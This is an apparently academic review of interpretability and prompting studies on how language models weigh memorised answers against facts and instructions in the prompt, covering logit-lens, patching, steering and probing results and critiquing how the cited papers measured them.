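Even with a fixed set of answers, a better rule for choosing among their scores may recover only part of what the model has computed. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) asked five models whether recorded speakers sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. Across two collections of recordings, the models' answers were 47.4% accurate on average, while a linear classifier applied to the hidden state at the same position reached 75.2%. They split this difference into the part that a fitted rule could recover from the four answers' logits and the part that required the hidden state. Both parts were above zero in all ten combinations of model and collection.

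The amount that a rule fitted to the four answer scores could recover varied greatly. On one collection, it raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 70.3% to 90.0%, close to the 95.9% possible from the hidden state. On the same recordings, it raised Phi-4-MM's accuracy only from 27.9% to 35.4%, although 72.2% was possible from the hidden state. Adding a fixed amount to each answer's logit, without using any correct labels, recovered between 27% and 87% of the gain available from a fitted rule. The second account fits Qwen2-Audio well on these recordings but Phi-4-MM poorly, at least when only the four answer scores are considered. Peng and Nuchged didn't test whether the scores of other tokens contained the missing information.

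One of their experiments closely resembles latent alignment. They replaced part of Qwen2-Audio's hidden state for one recording with the corresponding part from another, in which the same speaker said the same words with a different emotion. This moved the answer scores towards the second emotion by 0.190, usually too little to change the top answer. At a temperature of 1, a change of that size in the margin between two answers raises the odds of one over the other by about 21%, so sampling would show the effect only over many draws. The first two accounts describe this result equally well, the first as a shift too weak to change the top answer and the second as a shift that greedy decoding concealed.

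They differ more when the margin is wide. In the Blur question, "Europe" is still about 100 times as probable as "Australia", so the greedy answer is a fair summary of the distribution. A higher temperature would make "Australia" more common, but it would also make irrelevant tokens more common. We still need to explain why the memorised answer keeps such a large lead in these cases. The third account attributes the lead to competition in the network's last layers.

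## The third account: memory wins inside the network

According to the third account, wide leads such as that of "Europe" over "Australia" build up inside the network, where some components promote the memorised answer and others promote the one in the prompt. These components settle which answer leads before the model computes its output scores, so a remedy would have to act on earlier layers.

Rana provides the most detailed evidence, from a simpler kind of conflict. Rana had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, complete sentences such as "The capital of France is" in one word, with or without an instruction not to use the obvious word. This instruction tells the model to avoid a word instead of supplying an answer to adopt, but both kinds of prompt work against a completion the model learned in training. The figures below come from the corrected version of the study, for which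 Rana reran every experiment because the first version had errors in several measurements.

### Semantic pressure

Rana's measure of the model's initial inclination towards the forbidden word is semantic pressure. It is the probability, without the instruction, that the answer's first word is the forbidden one:

P₀ = Σᵥ P(v) × P(end | v)

Here v runs over the word's spellings, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". P(v) is the probability of the tokens that make up that spelling, and P(end | v) is the probability that the word ends there. The last term excludes longer words such as "Parisian".

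The 2,500 prompts included idioms, facts, common-sense statements and surreal invented scenes. A second model answered each one without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word. Qwen then answered each prompt 16 times with the instruction in place, producing 40,000 samples in all.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Samples containing the forbidden word |
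|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a logistic curve to the samples:

p(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

The curve rises from 5% at zero pressure to 45% at a pressure of 1. It fits the averages well but explains little of the variation between individual prompts. Even in the highest group, the model avoided the forbidden word in 56% of samples. A strong prior therefore makes failure more likely but does not guarantee it. The six cases that Bi and colleagues published showed no such pattern, but six selected cases are too few to reveal one.

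### What the instruction did to the forbidden word

For the rest of the analysis, Rana classified each prompt by its greedy answer under the instruction. The answer contained the forbidden word in 624 cases (failures) and avoided it in 1,876 (successes). Among prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and only 0.19 in failures. Among prompts with a pressure below 0.2, the instruction lowered the probability by an average of 0.02 in successes but raised it by 0.41 in failures.

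Part of this contrast follows from how Rana defined failure. Suppose a forbidden word has a pressure of 0.95 and only one rival. If the instruction lowers the word's probability below 0.5, the greedy answer avoids it, and the prompt counts as a success with a fall of more than 0.45. Any smaller fall counts as a failure, so the two averages would differ even if the instruction's effect varied smoothly across prompts. Rana acknowledges this but argues that the definition doesn't account for the size of the gap or for the rise at low pressure. The rise, however, does seem to follow largely from the definition, because a word with a probability below 0.2 rarely ranks first unless something raises it. The definition can't explain why the instruction raised a forbidden word's probability at all, as it did in most of the 62 failures among the 1,004 low-pressure prompts.

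Rana's figures divide the failures into three kinds, and the same effects also occur among the successes:

| Effect of the instruction on the word's probability | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less, or left it unchanged | 32.9% | 33.1% |

In the first kind, which Rana calls priming, naming the forbidden word appears to have made it more likely. The second kind is the closest to latent alignment, because the instruction moved the probability in the right direction but not far enough. The third kind is about as common among successes, many of which began with so little pressure that there was almost nothing to suppress.

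The comparison with successes also ruled out Rana's hypothesis that models fail when they attend more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". That pattern occurred in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes.

### The last six layers

Rana used three methods to find where successes and failures diverge. The first, the logit lens, shows which words a model would rank highest if it stopped after a given layer. It converts the residual stream at that point into probabilities using the model's own final rescaling and output matrix.

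Qwen's layers run from 0 to 27. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero in all groups. Without the instruction, it then rose almost identically in the prompts that would succeed and those that would fail once the instruction was added. With the instruction, it peaked around layer 25 in successes and then fell, while in failures it kept rising. Among high-pressure prompts, it ended at 0.22 in successes and 0.86 in failures. Without the instruction, the same two groups ended at 0.93 and 0.94.

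If we assign all the remaining probability to a single rival, we can roughly convert these averages into margins. By this estimate, the instruction reduced the margin by about 3.9 in successes and 0.9 in failures. The typical high-pressure failure is therefore closer to the Spanish case, where the prompt reduced the margin by 0.7, than to the French case, where the margin fell by 6.5, almost to zero.

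*Memory vs. Context?* applied the logit lens to prompts that named a false capital city, which put the text in conflict with the model's memory. In all four model families, the memorised and supplied answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. However, the lens shows only what the output matrix can decode, so a decision might form earlier in a format the lens misses. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of contradictory instructions and trained probes to predict which one the response would follow. The probes' accuracy rose sharply in the early layers and levelled off around layer 10, with AUCs above 0.89.

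Rana's second method, direct logit attribution, splits the forbidden word's final logit into each component's contribution. In layer 27, for high-pressure prompts with the instruction, the feed-forward network added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The feed-forward network accounts for about 2.8 of the 3.2 logits separating the two groups in that layer. Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly the same in both groups.

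These results fit the common view that feed-forward networks hold most of a model's factual memory. *ParamMute* (2025) likewise found that unfaithful answers to questions about retrieved documents coincided with greater activity in some feed-forward layers. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) casts doubt on this view. It describes experiments in which removing most of the feed-forward neurons under study hardly changed the predictions.

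Attribution has its own limits. Rana applied it only to the forbidden word's logit, which is a less reliable guide than the margin. The feed-forward network also works on what attention has already brought in, so a weak signal from the instruction could cause a stronger push towards the forbidden word.

The third method, activation patching, tests for causes by changing the model's internal state. Rana ran each of 250 prompts with and without the instruction. Rana then repeated the run with the instruction, but replaced the residual stream after one layer, at the position where the answer begins, with the residual stream from the run without the instruction. If the forbidden word then becomes more probable, the replaced state was helping to suppress it.

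In successes, replacing the state after any layer up to 17 changed the probability by less than 0.01. The change was at most 0.07 at layer 25, but 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. The layer 27 figure is less informative than it looks, because only the conversion to logits follows that layer, so replacing its state reproduces the output without the instruction. Since the change at layer 25 was small, the final two layers must have restored most of the suppression, and only attention could have brought the instruction to them from earlier positions. Attention therefore probably matters more than its direct contribution of −1.2 suggests.

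In failures, the same replacement lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15. Rana takes this as a sign of priming, but the choice of prompts exaggerates the effect. The patching sample drew equally from all five pressure groups, while 70% of all failures came from the highest group, where the instruction usually reduced the probability slightly.

The patching results are good evidence that the final layers carry out the suppression in this model and task, but weaker evidence that memory overrides a prompt that had otherwise worked. A failure could equally begin with a weak signal from the instruction, as in the first account, and appear in the last layers because the model turns the signal into word scores there.

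### What makes a prior strong

The usual explanation for a strong prior is repetition. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) proposes that when a fact appears often in the training data, the model associates its subject and answer more strongly and gives the answer a higher probability. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested models in ways that made them use memory as well as the text, for example by having the model commit to its own answer first. In these tests, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity reduced the odds of following the text by 31% to 40%. Llama followed the text on 84.6% of the facts it was least certain of and 53.8% of those it was most certain of.

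Repetition is only part of the explanation. In 17 of the 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?*, memorised capitals won clearly more often for frequently mentioned countries. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such relationship, possibly because models trained on much more text store even rare facts firmly enough that frequency no longer matters.

Augenstein reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change regularly than about facts that never do, and that whether a fact changes predicts this resistance better than its popularity does. This is surprising because a changing fact should leave several competing answers in memory, none much stronger than the others. Augenstein also cautions that models reject artificial test passages more often than documents from real searches, so tests that use artificial passages exaggerate the resistance.

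How often memory wins depends heavily on the type of fact. Across the 31 models, the memorised answer won 58% of the time for official languages, 30% for capitals and 7% for company headquarters. Some of the low rates arise because the models hadn't memorised the facts. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models, for example, couldn't name the author of any book in the test even without a conflict. But models with at least 1.4 billion parameters had memorised at least 85% of the official languages, so those questions did test memory against the text. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* also found that false statements swayed models less about real places than about invented ones, and the difference was especially clear for official languages. Three of the six cases that Bi and colleagues published, including the French one, ask for an official language, so the published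 cases may make memory look harder to override than it is for other facts.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the fact. *Memory vs. Context?* placed a false statement about a country's capital before a plain question, and Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital. When the same statement came before an unfinished sentence such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model preferred the memorised capital 95% of the time. The strength of a prior therefore depends on the prompt as well as the fact, and a semantic pressure measured with one wording may not hold for another.

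### Steering towards memory or text

If memory and context compete inside the network, changing the hidden states should change which one determines the answer. Steering changes these states by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built such a vector from pairs of sentences containing the same false answer. In each pair, one sentence applied the answer to the subject of the question, as in a claim that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. The other mentioned the answer in an unrelated remark about gardening. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states for each kind of sentence and subtracted one average from the other. Adding a positive multiple of this vector should push the model towards recall, and a negative multiple towards copying from the prompt.

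A multiplier of −3 was enough to induce copying at any of the three positions tested, and the output stayed fluent. Restoring recall took a multiplier of 30, which made the text much less fluent. It worked only when the researchers changed the states at the false answer's own tokens, which diverted attention from them. Intervening at the end of the prompt was too late. Rana saw effects only in the late layers, but worked at the position where the answer begins. The two results are compatible because early layers can process the false answer at its own tokens and later layers can collect the result.

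"Easier" describes the size of the push and its side effects, not how often it worked. On one set of questions, steering Gemma2-2B towards recall produced the memorised answer up to 66% of the time, while steering it towards copying produced the copied answer up to 34% of the time. The prompt also biased the comparison, because its instructions were to copy an answer from the text if it contained one and to use memory otherwise. Before steering, the models followed clear false statements almost every time, so steering towards recall had to overcome an explicit instruction. The copying tests used vague sentences that didn't address the question, so steering succeeded there if the model repeated an irrelevant name.

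Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, argue that a single direction can control whether a model follows its memory or the passage across many kinds of conflict. They selected questions that a model answered correctly on their own but got wrong when the prompt included a false passage. They then found the layer where the hidden states with and without the passage differed most in angle. At that layer, they subtracted the average state with the passage from the average without it. Adding this vector at the end of the prompt pushed answers towards memory, and subtracting it pushed them towards the passage. The table gives the results on counterfactual Natural Questions.

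| Model | Memorised answers, before and after steering towards memory | Contextual answers, before and after steering towards the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

Control vectors from random splits of the data had almost no effect. In three of the four models, steering shifted more answers towards memory than towards the text. The finding that copying is easier to induce may therefore depend on the prompt or on how researchers measure ease.

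The same vector worked on some other tests but not all. In Llama, it raised the share of memorised answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on one set of false statements, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on another. Steering towards the text raised Llama's score from 62% to 82% on questions about retrieved documents with deliberate errors, but only from 33.6% to 35.0% on a test of following formatting rules.

The vector may also capture whether the prompt includes a passage, which is simpler than a choice between sources. Lou and colleagues built control vectors by comparing questions alone with questions that followed an irrelevant or supporting passage, so neither comparison involved a conflict. On the first set of false statements, steering towards memory with these vectors raised memorised answers from 15.9% to 74.0% and 72.6%, compared with 86.5% for the conflict vector. Most of the effect in that direction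 thus came from the difference between having a passage and having none. Steering towards the text depended more on the conflict. The conflict vector raised contextual answers from 81.7% to 96.5%, while neither control vector raised them above 84.4%.

Steering towards memory caused errors even when nothing contradicted the model's memory. On questions that the models answered perfectly without a passage, it cut accuracy to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the test set. A vector that only strengthened memory should not have changed those answers. Lou and colleagues call the direction "a useful control axis rather than a complete mechanism".

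### Correct answers in the hidden states

Another argument for the third account is that a model's hidden states sometimes reveal the right answer when its output is wrong. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tested this with yes/no questions about invented situations that contradict common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on questions where the text and common sense agreed, then applied it to 80 where they conflicted. In each of eight models, the probe found the answer supported by the text at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time.

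Three interventions tested whether the models used this information. Removing the probed direction from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state eliminated 96% of the difference between its output distributions for paired questions that reversed cause and effect, while removing a random direction barely changed it. But moving the state along the probed direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole state at layer 27 with one from a common-sense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. The model has 28 layers, so a state taken this close to the output already largely contains the other question's answer, and correcting about half of the yes/no errors this way is unremarkable.

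Changing the question format made a much bigger difference. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 26.3% of the ordinary yes/no questions but 98.8% when it chose between two labelled arrows showing which event caused the other. The two formats don't test quite the same thing, but the result suggests that information about causal direction can reach the output, which makes it hard to attribute the yes/no errors to memory erasing the text's evidence inside the network. Recalibrating the yes/no scores helped little here, though it had greatly improved results on the logic task under the second account.

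The probe may also have detected something other than the answer. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label it learned was partly confounded with how each question was asked. In a stricter test, they wrote six kinds of passage that separated direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's own yes/no answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them to explain. When they left two of the six kinds out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model still answered every question correctly.

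Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found a similar gap and reduced it. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option that the model would choose. They then adjusted the hidden state so that the second probe's prediction agreed with the first's, which improved the models' accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe beat the model by 21.3 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but by only 0.2 points on science and mathematics questions and not at all on another science test. The gap was small where the task mainly required recalling facts. Because they trained the first probe on labelled questions from each test, some of its advantage may also have come from patterns in the tests.

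### Signals that the model may not use

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example of information that is present in a model but unused. It studies small transformers that process strings of nested brackets, a task whose correct procedure is known. Probes could read from the hidden states how deeply the brackets were nested, a measure of distance within the nesting, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next ruined it.

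Larger models show the same problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many separate features, to find the features the probe relied on most. Removing features selected partly by their level of activity changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the probe's top features.

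Changing an answer by steering doesn't prove a mechanism either, because a large enough disturbance can change an answer by disrupting the model in general. Zeng used a steering vector to try to make Llama-3.1-8B favour the system prompt, which the application's developer writes, over the user's message. When the system prompt asked for at most five words and the user for at least thirty, the vector shortened the answer as intended, but at high strengths so did a random vector of the same magnitude. When Zeng swapped the instructions, the steering vector still shortened the answer, which now went against the system prompt. Without these two checks, the vector would have seemed to control which instruction the model follows.

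Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether a signal readable from a model's hidden states could correct its actual mistakes. They gave 400 medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard, to Qwen2.5-7B. A probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's written responses flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%). Basu and colleagues report this as a gap of 53 percentage points, although an AUC and a detection rate measure different things. A better method of reading the responses raised the detection rate to 73%.

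The mix of cases in the test probably also helped the probe. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell these two sources apart would reach an AUC of about 0.83 without detecting any hazards.

The strongest steering that Basu and colleagues tried corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, steering corrected 5 and spoiled 5, about the same as a random vector. The researchers also found 3,695 sparse-autoencoder features associated with hazards at layer 14, the middle of the network. Setting the 20 most strongly associated features to their typical levels in correct detections changed none of the model's hazard classifications. They suggest that later layers compensated, but those features may never have affected the model's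 output.

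## Is it the instruction or the supplied fact that raises the probability?

In all three accounts, the instruction to follow the supplied text is what makes that text's answer more probable. But the prompt usually adds both this instruction and a sentence that contains the answer. If the sentence alone causes the rise, the published shifts show how models react to words in a prompt and are weak evidence that models respond to a request for faithfulness.

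### One set of numbers with two descriptions

Four of the six cases in *PromptCD* first appeared in the group's 2024 study of in-context editing. All 16 logits and all 16 ranks are identical in the two papers, and both tables misspell "English" as "Egnlish" in the *Screen International* row. The descriptions differ:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers obtained the cases | In-context editing | "positive prompts carrying counterfactual information" |
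| What the arrows show | Change after adding editing prompts | Change after adding positive prompts |
| Name for the false sentence | Edit | Counterfactual information |
| Name for the answer it supports | New | Contextual |
| Cases | Two successes and two failures | The same four, plus one success and one failure |

A model's logits depend on every word in the prompt, so an extra instruction would have changed at least some of them. The two tables almost certainly report the same runs. In 2024, Bi and colleagues added editing prompts such as "Assume Tesla's CEO is Jack Ma" to the bare question, and their description mentions no request to answer faithfully. If that description is complete, the four cases can't show the effect of such a request, because the prompts didn't contain one. If the prompts did contain one, it was added together with the false fact, and the arrows show only their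 combined effect. The two new cases in the 2026 table have the same caption and the same problem.

Bi and colleagues define a positive prompt as an instruction that encourages a behaviour. For the 2026 caption to be accurate, the definition would have to cover any text that pushes the model towards the wanted answer, including the false fact itself. They also confuse instructions with supplied facts elsewhere in the paper, in a table of 24 accuracy scores reprinted from 2024. Half of those scores originally belonged to a decoding method that contrasted the prompt containing the edited fact with the bare question, but the new table attributes them to the method that contrasts a positive instruction with a negative one.

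### What the negative prompts add

The 2026 paper contains better evidence about instructions, since the scores of contextual answers rose under positive prompts but hardly changed under negative ones. The strength of this evidence depends on which prompts contained the false fact, which is unclear from the description of the analysis.

If both the positive and the negative prompts contained the fact, its presence can't explain the difference between them, so the instruction must have mattered. If the baseline was also the question alone, the effect was large, because the negative instruction cancelled nearly all of the rise that the fact would otherwise have caused. Bi and colleagues favour this kind of reading when they write that negative prompts made the context effectively "invisible". But if the negative prompts left the fact out, nothing in them favoured the contextual answer, and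 its score would have stayed flat whatever the instruction said.

Their accuracy tests, which keep the passage and change the wording around it, also suggest that instructions affect answers, so the instruction probably has some effect. The published logits can't show how much of the shift in a case like the French one is due to the instruction.

### Repeating a word raises its score

The supplied sentence could raise an answer's score without any instruction, even if the model doesn't use what the sentence asserts. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) placed a short context before a question and measured the logits of the words in that context. They used GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, including the base version of Llama-2-7B. Some contexts were about the same topic as the question, some were irrelevant, and some were a single random word, such as "Promotion" before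 a question about the colour of mangoes.

The repeated word's logit and probability rose in every setting, including the random one. Niu and colleagues call this effect contextual entrainment. Words that began with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 could become 10 to 100 times as probable. With irrelevant or random contexts, the correct answer's logit fell slightly in four of the five models. Bi and colleagues report a very similar pattern for positive prompts.

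*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the effect as a difference in log-probability:

Δ log π(w | c, q) = log π(w | c, q) − log π(w | q)

Here w is a word that appears in the context c, and q is the question. The published cases use the same comparison in logits, between the score with the added text and the score without it. In all six, the false sentence names the contextual answer and not the memorised one, so entrainment would favour the contextual answer.

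As a rough estimate, if repetition makes the contextual answer 10 to 100 times as probable and the memorised answer's probability stays the same, the margin narrows by 2.3 to 4.6. In the French case the margin narrowed by 6.5, so repetition could plausibly account for between a third and two thirds of the shift. It would account for much less of the shift in the Bulgarian case, where the margin narrowed by 17.3. In the Spanish case the margin narrowed by only 0.7, less than we would expect from repetition alone, so the effect can't be a fixed bonus for every word.

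What the sentence asserts also matters. When Niu and colleagues asked which continent Greece is in, the false statement "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" by more than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia", though neither statement was about Greece.

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) more directly compare mentioning an answer with asserting it. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions and paired each with two misleading sentences that supported the same wrong option. One sentence falsely gave that option as the answer to the question, while the other truthfully gave it as the answer for a different year, place or entity. They tested six open models on the questions that each model answered correctly without any context.

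When the prompt didn't say how to use the context, the false sentence led the models to choose the wrong option in 75.4% of cases, and the true but inapplicable sentence did so in 29.3%. The wrong option appeared in both sentences and in the list of answers in every condition, including the one without context, so its presence alone can't explain the difference of 46 percentage points. The experiment also shows that a false statement can overturn a correct answer most of the time, even when the prompt doesn't ask the model to follow the text.

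### Naming a word in order to forbid it

If repetition raises a word's score, an instruction that forbids the word may raise it too. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine open models with 5,000 short prompts. Each prompt introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a particular word, and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. For example, a prompt about farm animals forbade the word "sheep" and then discussed cows and pigs. The researchers measured the forbidden word's log-probability at the end of each prompt.

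In most models, the word was much more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of intervening text. The difference was largest when that text was about the same topic and smallest when it repeated what came before. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no difference.

This baseline can't isolate the effect of forbidding a word, because any word might be more probable soon after it appears than a thousand tokens later. Mann and colleagues also had a neutral condition without the instruction, but that condition also leaves out the word. A comparison with "Please mention sheep", or with a sentence that merely contains "sheep", would separate the effect of naming the word from the effect of forbidding it. The researchers also didn't check how often the models wrote the forbidden word.

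Still, the study and the Qwen prompts in which Rana's instruction made the forbidden word more likely both illustrate why a rise in probability is poor evidence of compliance. Mann and colleagues also disabled attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They classified 26.7% of the heads as raising the forbidden word's probability and 29.7% as lowering it. So a model could respond to the mention of a word and to its prohibition through different components, and the output would depend on their relative strength.

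### The wording of the claim

A fact and an instruction can be hard to separate. "Assume Tesla's CEO is Jack Ma" supplies a fact and also tells the model to treat it as true. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, measured how much such wording matters. They took 3,462 facts, chose a false answer for each, and expressed each false answer in 19 ways, including a plain statement, a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), a supposition, an appeal to an authority and a report of someone else's belief.

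After each claim, they asked the model two yes/no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. They counted the claim as accepted only if the model said no to the true answer and yes to the false one, which guards against a general preference for "yes" or "no". Their score is the share of accepted claims among all responses that consistently followed either the claim or memory, which makes it the counterpart of the memorization ratio.

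Across 16 models, commands, suppositions, formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and language addressed to a child ranked above average in persuasiveness. Questions, hedged claims, reports of belief and counterfactual conditionals ranked below it. All 19 versions asserted or implied the same false answer, so that answer can't explain the ranking. The 2024 editing prompts used a supposition, one of the more persuasive forms, and may have gained some of their effect from the word "Assume". But the significance test compared average ranks, so it shows that wording has a consistent effect without measuring how far it moves the margin.

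An instruction's effect also depends on its wording. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared equivalent instructions about exact counts on nine models. Compared with a short positive version, compliance was about 21 percentage points lower for one version with "avoid", 18.2 points lower for a positive version that placed the target later in the sentence, and 6.7 points lower for a longer positive version. Much of the apparent effect of negative wording may therefore come from length and word order. Bi and colleagues' two example instructions are well matched in this respect, since each has ten words and opens with "Please answer the question".

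### A design that separates the causes

To find out what the instruction contributes, researchers need to vary it independently of the fact. For the French case, the design could use these nine prompts, with the margin in each cell:

| Sentence supplied | Positive instruction | Neutral or no instruction | Negative instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 7.055 | Unknown |
| The official language of Jamaica is English | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
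| The official language of France is English | 0.516, by the 2026 caption | 0.516, by the 2024 caption | Unknown |

The sentence about Jamaica has the same length and structure as the one about France, and it contains "English" without making a false claim about French. It also gives the positive instruction a text to refer to, which an empty context would not. With M for the margin, the published shift of 6.539 is the sum of three steps:

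- **Mention:** M(none, neutral) − M(Jamaica, neutral)
- **Claim:** M(Jamaica, neutral) − M(France, neutral)
- **Instruction:** M(France, neutral) − M(France, positive)

The total is consistent with any division among the three. The instruction might account for most of it or none of it, or the instruction could have widened the margin slightly while the sentence narrowed it by more than 6.539.

If models respond to the instruction, the margin in the France row should be smallest under the positive instruction and largest under the negative one. The Jamaica row is a control, because nothing in the text's meaning favours "English" there. If the positive instruction narrows the margin in that row too, it is probably just making the model more likely to copy words from the prompt. The researchers should also sample complete answers for every cell.

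Parts of this design already exist. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) kept an imaginary premise in place but began the next sentence with "In reality", a cue to return to ordinary facts. Most models still largely followed the words in the premise, though GPT-3 was somewhat more sensitive to the cue. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) uses pairs of prompts that have the same false sentence and question and differ only in whether the instruction is to follow the context or prior knowledge. These pairs cover the two ends of the France row.

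Wang and colleagues come closest to the full design because they tested the same contexts with and without an instruction. The instruction was to use only context that applied to the question and otherwise to choose "Insufficient information". When the context was true but inapplicable, the instruction roughly halved the rate at which models chose the wrong option, mainly because they abstained far more often. It also lowered accuracy when the correct context was present. An instruction can therefore make a model look more careful without making it better at using the text, and this would not show up in a test that scores only two answers.

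*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) shows why to include a control sentence. Rastogi had open models choose between candidates with short profiles and state what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Rastogi then added either the missing fact or an unrelated sentence of similar length to the profile of either the rejected candidate or a candidate the model hadn't mentioned.

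In a run with four candidates, there were 25 items on which only the missing fact made the model switch to the rejected candidate and 7 on which only the unrelated sentence did, which suggests that content has an effect. But the clearest result, from a run with six candidates, involved only the unrelated sentence. On 36 items, it made the model switch when placed with the rejected candidate but not when placed with the unmentioned one, and on 9 items the reverse happened. So the position of a sentence can change the answer even when its content is irrelevant.

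Order matters for false facts too. When Wang and colleagues supplied both a correct and a false sentence, the models gave the false answer in 38.1% of cases if the false sentence came first and 3.9% if it came second. The supplied sentence should therefore be in the same position in all nine prompts above.

### What a single token can show

The capturing algorithm records only positions where one of the two answers supplies the top token, so one of them ranks first in every recorded case. This holds before and after the prompt in all six published examples. A rise in the number of contextual answers at rank 1 therefore means that greedy decoding writes something different at that position, and it isn't separate evidence of a hidden tendency. A fixed opening, such as "The official language is", would let researchers compare all the prompts at the same position, including cases where a third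 answer ranks first.

Matching by substring is another source of error, and Rastogi found how serious it can be by checking the software's results against the original text. One rule looked for words about parentage and accepted "son" inside "person" and "Johnson", which misclassified 112 of 127 items. In 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check, another rule, meant to extract the model's choice, returned an option that the model had just rejected. That error would have made six of the twelve main comparisons statistically significant instead of four.

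Researchers have also compared the probabilities of a response's first token with the answer the model then writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities poorly predicted the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote to multiple-choice questions. Rastogi notes that the two disagreed more than 60% of the time on one set of subjective questions. A model may write "My answer is" before it names an option, so its first token may not be part of the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers were also more stable than first-token answers when the researchers altered the questions. The two agreed in only one of the models, where they were similarly stable.

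These results don't fully apply to Bi and colleagues' algorithm, which waits until the model starts writing one of the answers. But a token's probability can mislead even when measured at a sensible position. In one of Rastogi's items, adding the missing fact made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct switch to the rejected candidate, but adding the unrelated sentence did not. When Rastogi forced the model to reply with a single letter, that candidate's probability rose from 0.055 to 0.079 with the missing fact and to 0.089 with the unrelated sentence. Across all the runs, the two measures agreed in direction on all six comparisons of content but disagreed on four of the six comparisons of position.

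Single-token readings fail completely for some models that reason before answering. Rastogi looked for the candidates' letters among the most probable next tokens, but never found all of them in 425 trials with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model always began with a marker that opens its reasoning, though its written answers were still usable.

Reading the logits after the reasoning doesn't solve the problem. If r is a possible chain of reasoning, the probability of an answer is a sum over all such chains:

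p(answer | prompt) = Σᵣ p(r | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, r)

A measurement at the final answer gives only the last factor, for the one chain the model wrote. By then the reasoning has often named the answer, so the margin will be wide in one direction or the other. A prompt could double the number of chains that end in "English" without changing the final margin in any of them.

The opening words are no better a guide. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B gave its top first token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems and the twentieth-ranked token about 0.0000003. Forcing it to start with less probable tokens hardly changed its accuracy. In the base version, which lacks the later training, accuracy fell from 70.0% with the top token to 55.3% with the twentieth.

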